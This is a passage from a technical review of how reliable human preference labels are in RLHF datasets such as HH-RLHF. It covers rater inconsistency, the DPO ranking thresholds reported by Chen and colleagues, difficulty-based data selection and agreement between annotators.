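Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, wording questions more carefully when people construct their preferences as they answer, and fixing the instructions or interface when those cause the problem. They would use methods for representing diverse views only on the preferences that remain. Otherwise, a developer might train a model to respect a minority opinion that nobody holds.

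The researchers first looked for evidence in PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored chatbot answers from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases where one person had given the same answer, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. One rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a real but unformed view.

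These cases show that the problem exists, but not how common it is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The classes also depend on how the researchers interpreted each case. And inconsistent scores don't imply that a rater would choose inconsistently between two responses. The rater who gave the greeting both 10 and 100 might reliably prefer it to a rude reply.

### When wording changes a judgement of harm

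Ghafouri and colleagues also used harm ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs of prompts equivalent despite different wording. On these, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for dangerous changes to a nuclear reactor's boron controls 100 and a differently worded version 0.

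The inconsistency varied by subject. Large differences appeared in 24% of the paired ratings for the reactor requests and 22% for two questions about reverse-engineering an app, but in only 5% for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs. This evidence is suggestive at best because it covers only three pairs of requests, but it fits the idea that people rate clear cases more consistently.

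The researchers then tested how removing inconsistent raters affects majority labels. They repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and called a prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. According to the main text, 18.6% of prompts change label. In the appendix, 17 prompts change label when only the more consistent half of raters remain, and 11 change when only the less consistent half remain. If these counts are out of all 150 prompts, removing the inconsistent raters changes about 11% of labels. The 18.6% figure seems to combine the two counts, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%.

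Even the lower figure is hard to interpret because of how the paper measures inconsistency. It compares the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, with the variance of random sets of that person's ratings. Someone who gives every self-harm prompt the same high score therefore counts as very consistent, and as more consistent than someone who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones. Li and colleagues had deliberately varied how harmful the prompts were, so the filter may have removed some of the more discerning raters. This could also help explain why the "consistent" raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average.

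The dataset also has an unusually high share of borderline cases. Li and colleagues aimed to draw 64% of the prompts from the middle three of eleven harm levels, so labels should change less often on an ordinary mix of requests.

Some of the disagreement in these ratings looks systematic. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher harm scores, while more educated people tended to give lower ones. But raters' traits and the interactions between them explained only about 7% of the variance in scores. The rest could reflect personal values the survey didn't measure, or judgements that the same rater would change on another day.

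### Secretly swapping the chosen answer

*Aligning to Illusions* tested how firmly people hold to a choice they have just made, using pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs and explained some of their choices on a separate page. In four of the trials, that page showed the answer they had not chosen, under a heading that said they had selected it as the better one.

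Participants pointed out the swap in 18 of the 200 trials, or 9%. Of the 50 people, 39 missed all four swaps. In one trial, a participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the substituted answer as specific and accurate, although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

The written explanations varied:

| What the explanation matched | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
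| The participant reported the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| The answer the participant had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The substituted answer | 42 | 21.0% |
| Neither, because it was too vague | 71 | 35.5% |

The experiment shows that people often remember their choices poorly or have little attachment to them. It also suggests that written explanations are a poor check on labels, since in about a fifth of the trials people gave reasons for an answer they had rejected.

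Failing to notice the swap does not show that the first choice was random. The explanation page displayed only one answer, so participants had to remember the other to notice the swap. Someone can pick the clearer of two similar answers for a good reason and forget the exact wording a moment later. In the 69 trials where the explanation matched the original choice, people seem to have remembered at least part of their reason for it. Some may also have noticed the swap and stayed silent, since nine participants who never objected during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

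### Asking the same people again

To find out whether people's choices are stable, researchers have to show them the same pair again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this kind, using answers that differed in how they used remembered information about the user. Ten participants judged the same pairs twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

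Suppose each person has a usual choice on every pair and departs from it with probability $q$, independently each time. Then the chance of giving the same answer twice is

$$P(\text{same}) = (1-q)^2 + q^2$$

A repeat rate of 68% gives $q = 0.2$. Under this assumption, one label in five would differ from the person's usual choice, not counting any disagreement with other people.

Participants repeated their choices less often when their first preference was weak. When they had first called an answer only slightly better, they chose it again in 17 of 29 cases, which is too close to half to rule out guessing. In the other comparisons, they repeated their choice in 34 of 46 cases. The study is far too small to estimate how often choices in HH-RLHF would be repeated, and Anthropic had already dropped the weakest preferences, which should have removed some of the least stable choices.

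Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many preferences are genuine. They think the usual assumptions work reasonably well when raters understand the criterion in the same way, have stable views and use an interface that records those views properly. Disagreement is then mostly random error, which combining votes can remove. Choices between answers of clearly different quality probably meet these conditions. If a user asks how to study for a test, few people would need to construct a preference between sensible advice and "That's a tough one", and most would choose the advice again a week later.

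## The view that difficulty comes from the model being trained

A pair that nearly every judge would decide the same way can still be hard for a model to learn. In one HH-RLHF conversation, a user wants a reliable VPN service and has just decided to check reviews on Trustpilot. The chosen answer gives about 150 words of advice on comparing services by speed, locations, supported devices and privacy. The rejected answer is "You're welcome." The advice rules out recommending specific services and then recommends one, but most readers would still find it more helpful.

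Chen and colleagues list this pair among those that are hard for Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. Before preference training, the model gave "You're welcome." a probability about 10¹⁹⁹ times higher than that of the long answer. The difference in length is enough to explain this gap. The long answer has roughly 190 tokens, and if each has a probability of 9%, which is ordinary for fluent text, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹⁹.

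On the model-centred view, many hard pairs are like this one. The label is correct, but the model starts far from it or isn't capable enough to pick up on what makes the chosen answer better.

### How low the loss must go

Chen and colleagues count a pair as correctly ranked when the model gives the chosen answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. A positive DPO margin does not guarantee this.

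Let $p_w$ and $p_l$ be the reference model's probabilities for the chosen and the rejected answer, and let $q_w$ and $q_l$ be the probabilities that the model in training gives them. Write $c$ for the reference log-ratio and $d$ for the log-ratio in the model being trained, with the chosen answer on top:

$$c = \log\frac{p_l}{p_w}, \qquad d = \log\frac{q_w}{q_l}$$

A positive $c$ means that the reference model favours the rejected answer. A positive $d$ means that the trained model favours the chosen one. Rearranging the terms of the DPO margin gives $\beta(d + c)$, so the loss on a single pair is

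$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(d + c)\big)$$

At the start of training $d = -c$, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.693. The model ranks the pair correctly exactly when $d \ge 0$, which is the same as a margin of at least $\beta c$. Since the loss falls steadily as the margin rises, this condition is equivalent to

$$\mathcal{L} \le -\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

This is Theorem 4.1 in the paper. The right-hand side depends only on $\beta$ and on how the reference model compares the two answers, so a pair's threshold can be hard to meet no matter how good its label is.

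Chen and colleagues print nine training pairs from HH-RLHF with their values of $c$. The table shows each pair's threshold, calculated with $\beta = 0.1$. This value is illustrative; they used it for Llama 2 but may not have used it for Pythia. The last column gives Pythia's loss after training, averaged over three runs.

| Subject of the conversation | Their class | $c$ | Loss needed for a correct ranking | Loss after training |
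|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPN services | Hard to learn | 457.6 | about 10⁻²⁰ | 3.05 |
| Bath toys | Hard to learn | 423.4 | about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 2.2 |
| Brainwashing | Hard to learn | 418.7 | about 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.95 |
| Skills of a receptionist | Easy to flip | 0.45 | 0.671 | 0.16 |
| Holidays in Austria | Easy to flip | 0.28 | 0.679 | 0.19 |
| Ruining a piano | Easy to flip | 0.26 | 0.680 | 0.86 |
| Margot Robbie films | Easy to learn | −522.5 | 52 | 0.003 |
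| Putting fondant on a cake | Easy to learn | −562.1 | 56 | 0.052 |
| Twice-baked potatoes | Easy to learn | −675.9 | 68 | 0.16 |

For the piano pair, a drop in loss from 0.693 to 0.680 is enough to correct the ranking. The VPN pair's ranking would become correct only at a loss so close to zero that no ordinary training run would reach it. The potato pair's ranking is correct from the start, and would become incorrect only if its loss rose above 68.

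The value of $c$ can easily be large. If the chosen answer is 21 tokens longer than the rejected one and each extra token has a probability of 9%, $c$ is about 50, and the model's loss must fall to 0.007.

A smaller $\beta$ makes the thresholds look less extreme. With $\beta = 0.01$, the loss on the VPN pair must fall to 0.010. But the model still has to change just as much, because the log-ratio must rise by the same 457.6.

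Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO, a variant of DPO that trains the model towards a fixed margin on each pair instead of an ever larger one. If $c$ is greater than that margin, a model that reaches zero loss on a pair will rank that pair wrongly.

### Why training slows before the ranking changes

The strength of the gradient on a pair depends on its margin, which measures how far the log-ratio has moved, regardless of how far it still has to go. All pairs start with a gradient weight of 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight falls below 0.01 once the log-ratio has moved by 50. At that point, the VPN pair's log-ratio would still have another 400 to go, with almost no gradient left to move it.

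Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this "premature satisfaction" in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. In their example, $\beta = 1$ and the reference model gives the rejected answer 20 times the probability of the chosen one ($c = 3$). Training reduces this ratio to 2.7. The margin is then 2 and the gradient weight has fallen to 0.12, although the model still favours the rejected answer.

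A better reference model agrees with the preference labels more often, but still disagrees on many pairs. Yuan and colleagues compared three versions of Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preference labels come from GPT-4. Even the best version, which had already had preference training, ranked the rejected answer higher in about 45% of pairs.

Yuan and colleagues then changed the DPO loss to treat the reference model as neutral on these pairs, which keeps the gradient strong until the model being trained favours the chosen answer. Across their benchmarks for chat models, they report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over ordinary DPO. If most labels on these pairs were wrong, training harder on them should have made the models worse. The improvement is therefore good evidence that a pair's label can be useful even when the reference model disagrees with it. But the change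 affects nearly half the dataset, and a smaller group of wrong labels could be hidden among those pairs.

Whether the slowdown is a fault depends on what DPO is supposed to achieve. Chen and colleagues also work out what a perfectly trained model would do if a share $\alpha$ of people preferred the chosen answer:

$$d^* = -c + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

Here $d^*$ is the ideal model's value of $d$. Since $d$ starts at $-c$, the last term is how far the log-ratio moves. If 98% of people prefer the chosen answer and $\beta = 0.1$, the shift is 39. Any pair with $c$ above 39 should then keep its wrong ranking, even after perfect training. The ideal model would correct the VPN pair only if all but about one person in 10²⁰ preferred the long answer. So a model that leaves this ranking unchanged may already be optimal under the training objective, and it is misleading to call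 the pair "hard to learn".

Chen and colleagues argue that real models still fall well short of the ideal. On a dataset with four human votes per pair, four public chat models ranked 40–42% of pairs correctly. By the formula above, perfectly trained versions would have ranked 93–99% of pairs correctly at the middle value of $\beta$ they tried. However, this calculation treats four unanimous votes as 99.9% agreement. If only 84% of people preferred an answer, four random voters would all choose it half the time, and the ideal shift would be about a quarter as large. The gap between real and ideal models is therefore probably smaller than they estimate.

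### Training runs on HH-RLHF

Models not yet trained on HH-RLHF preferences rank slightly more than half of the dataset's pairs wrongly. Chen and colleagues tested 14 public models on a sample of 1,000 training pairs, and each model ranked between 46.0% and 47.0% of them correctly. GPT-2, from 2019, did as well as models with 7 billion parameters, so these scores can hardly reflect an ability to judge answers. Accuracy is probably below 50% because chosen answers tend to be longer, and models assign lower probabilities to longer answers. When the researchers adjusted for length, accuracy rose to between 52.6% and 55.6%, still not far above chance.

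They then trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF with DPO, three times each. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, they followed 1,000 training pairs and recorded when the model's ranking of each changed. The average loss fell steadily, but at the point of lowest validation loss, where training would normally stop, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it had ranked wrongly at the start. Training had mostly widened the margins on pairs the model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only much later, when the model was overfitting. The other models and runs followed the same overall pattern.

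If about 53% of pairs start with the wrong ranking and at least 90% of those keep it, nearly half of the dataset counts as unlearned. The highest estimate of label noise in HH-RLHF is 39%, so many of the unlearned pairs must have correct labels, and bad labels can't be the main reason DPO leaves rankings unchanged.

A model can rank pairs of responses incorrectly and still behave as the labels suggest. Suppose a model replies "You're welcome." 10% of the time and gives some longer, helpful answer the other 90%. A helpful answer can be worded in so many ways that each wording has a tiny probability, lower than that of "You're welcome." The model would therefore get every pair that compares "You're welcome." with one of these helpful answers wrong, even though it usually gives a helpful answer.

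Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Early in training in their experiments, ranking accuracy rose together with the model's win rate, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to the reference model's. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

### The printed easy and hard pairs

Chen and colleagues observe that the hard pairs are much longer than the easy ones, and that in the easy pairs the chosen answer is generally "unambiguously better" than the rejected one. They support this with only a few printed examples and no systematic count, and the examples are mixed. If the chosen answers in easy pairs were clearly better across the dataset, a low reference log-ratio would be an easily computed sign of a clear label.

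Of the three easy pairs, only the one about potatoes clearly fits the description. In the fondant pair, both answers give a plausible way to apply the icing. In the Margot Robbie pair, a user has asked three times for films with the actress. The chosen answer asks the user to say more about her roles, the rejected one complains that the request is too broad, and neither names a film. Many judges would call this a tie, but the pair has the lowest loss of all nine.

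The hard pairs don't look especially ambiguous either. The chosen answer about bath toys lists about twenty ideas and breaks off mid-sentence, while the rejected one describes a toy horse and suggests looking for playsets. Some judges might prefer the shorter answer, but it's easy to see why others would prefer the list. In this pair and the VPN pair, $c$ is large because the chosen answer is long.

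The log-ratios of the easy pairs are harder to explain. For the potato pair, $c = -675.9$ requires the rejected answer to have a log-probability of −675.9 or lower. But the printed answer, "What is a twice-baked potato?", has only about nine tokens. Even nine tokens picked uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would have a log-probability of only about −97. The rejected answers in the other two easy pairs are also too short for their log-ratios. The numbers still illustrate the theorem, but the printed text doesn't reliably show what makes a pair easy.

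The reference log-ratio also doesn't show whether a label is right. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers only changes $c$ to $-c$. In one pair from the ensemble experiment, the worker apparently preferred "That's a tough one." to a paragraph of study advice. Any ordinary reference model would give the short reply a far higher probability, so $c$ would be strongly negative and the pair would count as easy, even though ten reward models scored the study advice clearly higher.

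The three pairs that Chen and colleagues call easy to flip provide similar evidence. Their values of $c$ are nearly the same, so the theorem does not distinguish between them. Pythia readily learned the receptionist pair, where either answer was reasonable to prefer. On the piano pair, whose label looks like a mistake, the loss rose from 0.693 to 0.86, so training moved the model away from the label. Three pairs prove very little, but the difference here seems to come from the quality of the labels rather than the log-ratio.

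All three hard pairs also ended with a loss above 0.693, which the theorem doesn't explain. Their gradients were as strong as any other pair's at the start, so training should have made at least some progress on them. A loss of 3.05 on the VPN pair corresponds to a margin of about −3, which means the model moved a long way in the wrong direction.

A known weakness of DPO may make these pairs hard. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh et al., 2025) finds that rejected answers have too much influence on the loss, so the method often fails to make chosen answers more probable. A margin can grow while both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls faster. If training on other pairs makes all text of this kind slightly less probable, long answers are affected most, because the drops in log-probability add up over their tokens. With $\beta = 0.1$, a 15% drop in the probability of each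 token in the long VPN answer would be enough to produce a margin of −3. Nobody has tested this explanation on these pairs, but it would make them hard for a reason unrelated to whether people agree on the label.

### Whether different models learn pairs in the same order

Reward models don't use a reference model, so the reference log-ratio can't explain why they also end up ranking about a quarter of HH-RLHF pairs against their labels. If the difficulty comes from the model in this case too, it must be due to another property of the model, such as limited ability.

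Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that some correctly labelled pairs are too difficult for a given model, and that training on them makes the model worse. Both their measures of difficulty are based on the DPO margin, so a pair with a large $c$ doesn't automatically count as difficult.

A pair's *learned step* is the point in training after which its margin stays above a threshold $\delta$:

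$$\mathrm{LS} = \min\big\{\,t_0 : m_t > \delta \ \text{ for all } t > t_0 \,\big\}$$

Here $m_t$ is the pair's margin at training step $t$, and $\delta = 0.4$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a margin of 0.4 gives the chosen answer a 60% chance of winning. The model never trains on the pairs being measured, so it can learn them only by generalising from other pairs.

Finding the learned step requires checking every pair after every update. Gao and colleagues therefore also use *validation loss*, the ordinary DPO loss of a model on a pair it was not trained on. They split the dataset in half, train a model on each half, and use each model to score the other half. They do this three times and average each pair's losses. The two measures rank pairs in nearly the same order, and their averages have correlations of 0.92 to 0.93 for each of the four models tested.

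To see whether the order in which pairs are learned depends on the model, Gao and colleagues trained four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, each on ten different subsets of UltraFeedback. They compared the learned steps of 300 test pairs across the 40 runs. The models learned some pairs almost at once and others only after more than 900 steps, and the order was very consistent between runs. Gao and colleagues show the correlations between runs in a colour chart but don't give a single figure.

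This consistency suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the pairs themselves, because if it came mainly from the quirks of one model, a different model should find different pairs hard. But we can't tell from the order alone why a pair is hard. A calculation with very large numbers would be hard for every small model. A mislabelled pair would also come last in every run, because a model that has learned the right pattern from other pairs will keep ranking its two responses in the opposite order to the label.

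### Whether larger models can use harder pairs

Experiments that vary model size provide better evidence for the capacity argument. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a small dataset which they describe as high-quality, moving from the easiest pairs to harder ones. At various points in training, they used a reward model, ArmoRM, to compare the models' answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4-turbo's. Results improved at first, then declined as the pairs became harder. Curves fitted to ten runs per size peaked after the easiest 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion and 81% for the 14-billion.

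The pairs between 64% and 81% seem to make the smallest model worse and the largest one better, which would be strange if most of their labels were wrong. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, neither changing the learning rate nor mixing random pairs into every batch prevented the decline, and flipping the hardest labels didn't help either. Gao and colleagues conclude that the harder pairs require distinctions that smaller models can't make.

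Another possible explanation is that larger models tolerate wrong labels better, as *Aligning to Illusions* found for reward models. If the share of wrong labels rises gradually from the easy pairs to the hard ones, a more tolerant model could train further into the hard pairs before the wrong labels outweighed the useful ones. The peak would then move to the right as model size increased, as Gao and colleagues found. Having people relabel the pairs between 64% and 81% would help settle this.

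The exact percentages are also uncertain, because each is the top of a fitted parabola, which is nearly flat there, so small changes in the results could move it by several points. They may not hold for HH-RLHF, which has different answers and probably noisier labels. The largest model had only 14 billion parameters. As models grow, the best share should keep rising towards 100% if the remaining 19% of pairs are merely difficult, but level off if they are mislabelled.

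Part of a pair's difficulty depends on the model being trained, though apparently a fairly small part. Pairs that are easy for the 3-billion-parameter model are usually easy for the larger ones, and pairs that are hard for the largest are usually hard for the smaller ones. But when Gao and colleagues ordered the 7-billion-parameter model's training data by the 3-billion-parameter model's ranking, the results were slightly worse than with the 7-billion-parameter model's own ranking.

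Other ways of measuring difficulty can lead to opposite conclusions about which pairs to use. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) divided UltraFeedback by the gap between a language model's ratings of the two answers. With ordinary DPO, pairs with small gaps trained more slowly and produced weaker models. Pairs with nearly equal ratings are more likely to be ambiguous than beyond the model's ability. By contrast, *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selected pairs with small differences in DPO score and found them the most useful for training, with the best results from 10–15% of the data. This selection may leave out many of the pairs that Gao and colleagues consider too difficult, because a large negative margin is not a small difference.

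### What the difficult pairs look like

Gao and colleagues also checked whether simpler features could identify the difficult pairs. These pairs tended to have longer answers, and the reward model ArmoRM more often scored their chosen answer well below the rejected one. But the easy, medium and difficult groups overlapped so much that neither length nor ArmoRM's scores reliably identified the difficult pairs. If most of those pairs were mislabelled, an outside reward model like ArmoRM should probably have separated them more clearly from the easy ones.

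They print three pairs from each of three difficulty levels, measured with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. In the easiest pairs, the chosen answer does what the user asked, while the rejected one is written in the voice of an excited child, full of giggles and bounces. A model can get these right just by recognising that style.

The middle examples come from around the 60% mark, where the model's performance starts to decline. In one, the user asks for the sum of 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012. The chosen answer is correct, while the rejected answer misreads both numbers and gives a total about ten times too small. Anyone with a calculator can confirm the label, but a small language model may be unable to tell which total is right. In another, the user asks for a translation from Japanese into Filipino. These examples fit the model-centred view most clearly, because the labels are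 correct and the difficulty comes from a skill the model lacks.

Gao and colleagues describe the hardest pairs in general as likely to be mislabelled, unusual in style or conceptually complex. For example, they consider the labels on two of these pairs wrong. In one, a user asks for punctuation in a short phrase about a ferry trip. The rejected answer adds it, while the chosen one goes on to describe the scenery at length. In the other, a user asks whether a sentence about World Cup tickets follows from a text. The rejected answer is "Yes." and the chosen one is a long, breathless reply in the same childish style that was rejected in the easiest pairs.

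A model that has learned from the easy pairs to avoid the childish style will rank the World Cup pair against its label, and a larger model would probably do so more strongly. The mislabelling view explains this pair better. Gao and colleagues' examples suggest that limited model ability matters most where performance begins to fall and that wrong labels matter most among the hardest pairs, but three pairs per level are too few to show where the main cause changes.

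## How often independent judges agree with the labels

When a label records a clear difference in quality, another careful person who sees the same two answers should nearly always pick the same one. Random guessing would match about half of the labels, so 60% agreement is much closer to guessing than to perfect agreement.

### Second opinions from people

Two studies compared new human choices with the original HH-RLHF labels. Bai and colleagues had Anthropic researchers judge about 320 pairs from the test set. *Aligning to Illusions* used the choices its 50 online participants made before the experimenters swapped anything.

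Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students in computer science relabel 720 pairs, half from each part of the dataset. Two students judged each pair and could say that neither answer was better. The study compared the students' labels with each other, not with the original workers' labels.

Two other projects, InstructGPT (an early OpenAI assistant from 2022) and *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), give a sense of how much agreement is normal. In *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers compared answers to mostly safety-related prompts, giving either one overall judgement or separate judgements of helpfulness and safety.

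| Who agreed with whom | On what | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic researchers with the original workers | About 320 HH-RLHF test pairs | About 63% |
| Online participants with the original labels | 300 short HH-RLHF test pairs | 56.1% |
| Students with each other, "neither" allowed | 720 HH-RLHF pairs | 59% |
| InstructGPT's labellers with each other | InstructGPT's own data | About 73% |
| Crowdworkers of Dai and colleagues with each other | One overall judgement | 61.7% |
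| The same project | Helpfulness alone | 69.0% |
| The same project | Safety alone | 66.5% |

Bai and colleagues call 63% agreement poor compared with similar work. The sample had only 320 pairs, so chance alone could move the figure by about 5 points in either direction. They also suspect the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. Agreement on typical pairs may therefore be somewhat higher.

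The 56.1% figure warrants more caution. *Aligning to Illusions* used only answers of 50 to 500 characters, which leaves out many pairs where one answer is far more thorough. It also asked participants which response was better, whereas the original workers on the harmlessness part had picked the more harmful one. A participant who values a direct reply to a risky request will disagree with some correct harmlessness labels.

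The results from Dai and colleagues suggest that the question judges are asked affects how often they agree. When workers had to weigh helpfulness against safety in a single choice, their agreement rate was 5 to 7 percentage points lower than when they judged each separately. Researchers who inspected a tenth of the labels approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but fewer than 80% of the overall ones. These approval rates are not comparable with the 63%, since it is easier to accept a label than to reproduce it without seeing it. Anthropic also kept the two criteria separate, so a conflict between them can't be the main reason its own workers disagreed with each other. It may explain some of the disagreement between those workers and later judges who were asked only a general question.

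### When judges may say "neither"

The students' 59% understates their agreement because they could also answer "neither". They named opposite winners on 19% of the pairs. On another 22%, one student named a winner and the other answered "neither". "Neither" made up 20% of all their answers, so both students must have chosen it on about 9% of pairs. They picked the same winner on the remaining 50%. When both students named a winner, they agreed 72% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's labellers.

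If every student without a preference had chosen at random, overall agreement would have been about 66%, close to the 63% between Anthropic's researchers and workers. Forced choices on pairs that many people find equal could therefore account for a fair amount of the disagreement, even though Anthropic had already removed the pairs its own workers found closest.

The students also scored each answer on its own from 1 to 5, at a different time. In 12% of cases, a student's scores favored one answer and the same student's side-by-side choice favored the other. Two different students favored opposite answers on 14% of pairs when they scored answers singly and 19% when they compared them directly. Students thus contradicted themselves almost as often as they contradicted each other. Changing the task could have caused some of these reversals, but much of the disagreement between people may occur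 because neither has a firm view.

Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few pairs are ambiguous in every format, because only about a quarter of the pairs on which two students disagreed strongly in one format also drew strong disagreement in the other. Two votes per pair are too few to support this conclusion. If 46% of pairs were ambiguous in both formats, and two students had a one-in-four chance of disagreeing strongly on each of those pairs, strong disagreement would appear on 11.5% of pairs in each format, close to the observed 10% and 13%. Only a quarter of those pairs would show it again in the other format, as in the study.

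### What 63% agreement can mean

Suppose that every pair has one better answer, and that two judges independently pick the worse one with probabilities $a$ and $b$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A = (1-a)(1-b) + ab$$

If the judges are equally unreliable, $a = b = e$ and the formula becomes $A = 1 - 2e(1-e)$. Setting $A = 0.63$ gives $e = 0.245$, so each judge errs on about one pair in four. If the researcher never errs, then $a = 0$ and the crowdworker must err on 37% of pairs.

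Agreement of 63% is also possible if nobody makes mistakes. Suppose a share $u$ of the pairs are so clear that everyone agrees, and judges choose at random on the rest. Then agreement is $A = u + (1-u)/2$, and setting $A = 0.63$ gives $u = 0.26$, so judges would be choosing at random on 74% of pairs.

These explanations imply very different things about the labels, but ten new votes per pair from people like the researchers would tell them apart:

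| Explanation of the 63% | Labels against a clearly better answer | Pairs with ten identical votes | Pairs that split 5–5 or 6–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and workers each err 24.5% of the time | 24.5% | 6% | 21% |
| Only workers err, 37% of the time | 37% | 100% | 0% |
| 26% of pairs are clear and 74% are toss-ups | 0% | 26% | 49% |

In their strong versions, the mislabelling view matches the row where only workers err, and the ambiguity view matches the row with toss-ups. Both rows fit the 63% agreement rate exactly, so we can't use that rate to tell which view is right. Collecting two or three votes per pair helps a little, but a 2–1 split can easily come from either one careless judge or a real toss-up.

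On the 320 pairs, Anthropic's reward model agreed with the workers more often than the researchers did, which counts against both strong versions. If workers made random errors on 37% of pairs, or chose 74% of their labels at random, no model could match more than 63% of their labels on average. The workers' labels therefore seem to follow some pattern that the researchers' choices did not, such as a shared preference for longer answers. With so few pairs, though, a small difference could be due to chance.

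The largest reward model also agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, as would be expected if training averaged out some of the workers' random mistakes. If those mistakes were the only reason the workers and researchers disagreed, a model that had learned to pick the better answer every time should have matched the researchers on at least 75.5% of pairs. It did not, so either the model was still far from always picking the better answer, or the researchers and workers wanted different things.

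Even ten votes from ten people would not show whether each person has a settled preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their own choices after three days only 68% of the time, so 63% agreement between strangers need not mean that they have different standards. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe the data needed to check this in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, another version of their position paper on unstable preferences. They recommend repeating items across sessions to detect answers from people with no opinion, and varying the wording of equivalent items to detect preferences that people form on the spot. They also recommend including several items for each criterion and information about the annotators, to find people who read "helpful" differently. A dataset with one vote per pair allows none of these checks.

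### Eight reward models and three new judges

An overall agreement rate doesn't show which labels are in dispute. Yeh, Wang and colleagues used a committee of reward models to sort the pairs before asking people about them, in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2025). In the first version, from October 2024, the committee was eight highly ranked public models, and the researchers counted how many scored the chosen answer higher than the rejected one.

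| Reward models that agreed with the label | Share of HH-RLHF pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 7.1% |
| One to three | 18.7% |
| Four to seven | 37.1% |
| All eight | 37.1% |

If the eight models had voted independently, each agreeing with the label two times out of three, all eight would have agreed with it on only 4% of pairs and opposed it on almost none. They were actually unanimous on 44% of pairs, so they largely share a view of what makes an answer better. In about 16% of these unanimous votes, they opposed the label. The label may be wrong in those cases, or the models may share a bias, and the votes alone aren't enough to tell which.

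Yeh and colleagues therefore had three people relabel 160 pairs. The judges could prefer either answer or mark the pair as "both good" or "both bad". In both parts of the dataset, when no reward model supported the label, the judges also usually found the rejected answer more appropriate. This is direct evidence that many of the labels in that 7.1% are mistakes.

Pairs where no reward model agreed with the label accounted for 64% of the mistakes the judges found. They probably account for a smaller share of the mistakes in the whole dataset, because they make up only 7.1% of its pairs. If the researchers sampled equal numbers of pairs from each of the four groups, that share would be about 25% to 40%, depending on which groups the other mistakes came from. Most wrong labels would then be on pairs where at least one reward model agrees with the label, and checking only the pairs where none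 agrees would miss them.

Yeh and colleagues also read the pairs and identified six sources of unreliable labels. They report how common each source was among pairs on which the three judges had low agreement, and separately among pairs where the judges agreed that both responses were bad.

| Source | What goes wrong | Poor agreement | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human mistake | The worker picked an answer that is clearly worse | Not given | Not given |
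| Subjectivity and missing context | The better answer depends on facts about the user, as with travel tips | 28% | Not given |
| Different criteria | One person wants a direct answer, another a follow-up question | 29% | 25% |
| Different thresholds | People notice the same flaw but disagree on how much it matters | 37% | Not given |
| Harmful suggestions in both | Both answers help with something harmful | Not given | 39% |
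| Misinformation or irrelevance in both | Both answers are false or off the subject | Not given | 36% |

Subjectivity, criteria and thresholds together account for 94% of the unreliability in pairs with poor agreement. This is weak support for the ambiguity view, because the way the researchers sorted the pairs makes a high figure almost inevitable. A clear mistake is a pair on which new judges agree that the original worker was wrong, so few clear mistakes can appear among pairs where the new judges disagree. The percentages describe why people disagree, but they don't measure how disagreement compares with error across the dataset.

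Disagreement over thresholds is also fairly mild. Typically, one judge marked both answers as bad or both as good, while one or two others preferred one of them, and nobody necessarily preferred the other. This fits the students' results, where disagreements between "neither" and a winner were more common than disagreements between opposite winners.

Even the printed example of a clear mistake leaves some room for doubt. A user looking for date ideas says that board games are a great idea and asks whether there are "any others" the assistant would recommend. In the chosen answer, the assistant claims expertise in board games and offers to design one. In the rejected answer, it suggests other activities. Yeh and colleagues quote the user as asking for other *activities*. The user had asked for a good activity one turn earlier but wrote only "any others" in the last question, so the original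 worker may have thought the user wanted more board games. Most people would probably still prefer the rejected answer, since the chosen one doesn't name any games.

### Why both answers are often bad in the harmlessness part

All eight reward models agreed with the label on 42.4% of helpfulness pairs but only 22.3% of harmlessness pairs. The three judges chose "both bad" most often for harmlessness pairs, mainly those on which the reward models disagreed with each other.

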